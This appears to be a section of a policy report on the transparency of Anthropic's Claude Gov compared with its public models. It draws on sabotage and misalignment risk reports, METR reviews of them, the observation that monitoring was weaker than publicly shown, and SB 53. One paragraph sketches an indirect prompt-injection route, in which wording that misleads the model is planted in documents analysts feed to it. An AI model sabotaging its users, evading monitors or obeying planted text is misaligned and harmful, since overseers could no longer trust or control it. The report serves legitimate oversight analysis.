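Claude Opus 4 makes a good comparison because Anthropic released it only a few weeks before announcing Claude Gov. The company explained why it had chosen ASL-3 for Opus 4 and described the safeguards at length. In October 2025 it also published an assessment of whether its models might sabotage the people using them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of the models taking misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

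Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* described its subject as the company's "deployed models as of Summer 2025", which taken literally includes Claude Gov. The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, describes the scope more narrowly as the use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 inside and outside the company. The report's conclusion should not be applied to a government variant with different training, even if Anthropic built it from one of those models.

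| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests | No results |
| Refusals and blocks | In one test, a classifier blocked about 18% of harmless biology questions | "Refuse less" with classified information; no rates |
| Alignment | Sabotage risk very low but not negligible | No results |
| Safeguards | A full report on classifiers, jailbreak tests and monitoring | A few facts from court records |
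| ASL decision | ASL-3 as a precaution, with reasons | Not stated |

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, but still documented it in detail. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company withheld the model from the public and released a 244-page system card for it on the same day. This weakens a possible objection from Anthropic that Claude Gov shouldn't be compared with Opus 4 because the public can use only Opus 4.

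The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives some idea of how detailed the document is. The day after publication, the company corrected two misspelled model names, removed a quotation that had come from a different model, and updated its account of an outside group's findings. Anthropic also published a risk report on Mythos Preview alone, concluding that the model seemed to be the best aligned it had released but could still take concerning actions.

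Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model and a big advance on earlier ones, whereas Claude Gov is probably a variant of a model that already had a system card. Most of Mythos Preview's early users also had no need to keep their work secret. Claude Gov therefore didn't need a 244-page system card like Mythos Preview's. A few pages on how it differs from its parent model would have been enough, and Anthropic evidently could have written them despite the restricted access.

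### The 2026 risk reports and METR's reviews

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic focused the misalignment chapter on two models. One is Mythos 5, which the National Security Agency may have run on its own network. The other is Model 2, an internal model that, according to Constantin, Anthropic does not plan to release. All of Anthropic's other models share a section of about a page.

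The chapter has no separate section on government deployments, only about a page on customers' use in general. There, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model is less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use it than when it is used inside the company. This may be right for most customers, who don't give Claude access to anything that could cause a catastrophe, but it is harder to assume for a military that uses Claude in operational planning.

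In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August chapter in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

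The review did not examine any government deployment. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could learn about Claude Gov only what Anthropic had written there. Their reasoning applies in part to Claude Gov. If today's models are too limited to cause a catastrophe by themselves, a variant with much the same abilities probably is too. But this offers little reassurance about later versions, because Anthropic is working to remove those limits.

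After reading the internal version, the reviewers also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had left out of the public report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, although METR made small changes after the company's feedback.

METR returned to the August report in November with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The November review covered AI research inside Anthropic, so it provides even less information about the government's use of Claude than the October review does.

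### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It took effect in January 2026, after Claude Gov launched, so it did not apply to that launch. It could apply to later versions, because the law counts making a model available to a third party as deployment, even if the public never gets access.

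However, SB 53 makes large allowances for federal work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, developers may redact their reports to protect national security, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. At most, SB 53 probably required a short and heavily redacted report on a newer Claude Gov model. The RSP does not settle whether it did, because Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

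### How much secrecy Claude Gov needs

Some details about Claude Gov would be dangerous to publish. A list of the languages it handles best would hint at which countries the agencies are watching, and sample questions from a refusal test could reveal a type of operation. Even the name of the base model could help a foreign intelligence service, which could experiment on the public version until it found wording that reliably misled the model, then plant that wording in documents it expected American analysts to feed to Claude Gov.

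Anthropic makes a similar argument about its work in general in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot share everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

These reasons hardly apply to Claude Gov's ASL. In June 2025, an ASL-3 label would have pointed to Opus 4, then the only public model at that level. Several model generations later, the label would narrow the possibilities much less. Disclosing a list of test categories would be safer still, because a foreign government can already assume that Anthropic tests whether its models can help with biological weapons. The facts that emerged in court, including the start date and the monitoring tool, have been public for months with no visible harm.

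Reason magazine was asking for this kind of basic information when it complained that Anthropic had not disclosed the government models' constitutions, though a constitution might reveal more about missions than an ASL would. But more statements from Anthropic would only partly help, because GovAI's point about self-reporting applies more strongly to a model that outsiders cannot test.

For its public models, Anthropic shows confidential information to outside evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate.

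The same approach could work for Claude Gov with cleared reviewers, like those in the Energy Department's 2024 evaluation. The current RSP would allow this, since it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review of a risk report. Reviewers may not reveal national security matters but are otherwise free to criticize. Anthropic would first have to include Claude Gov in a report, and the government would have to agree to give the reviewers access.

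Readers would still have to take much of such a review on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A review of Claude Gov would probably contain even more redactions, since the government would want to make its own.

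Independent review would also be harder to arrange. Scientists at the Energy Department have no reason to protect Anthropic's share price, but they work for the same government that uses the model. Reviewers chosen by Congress would be more independent of the Pentagon, but they might find it harder to get access.

Anthropic cannot set up a review by people with security clearances without the government's consent. It could take the much smaller step of publishing Claude Gov's AI Safety Level (ASL) and a list of the tests it went through on its own, unless its contracts forbid it. If the contracts do forbid it, Anthropic could at least disclose that they do.
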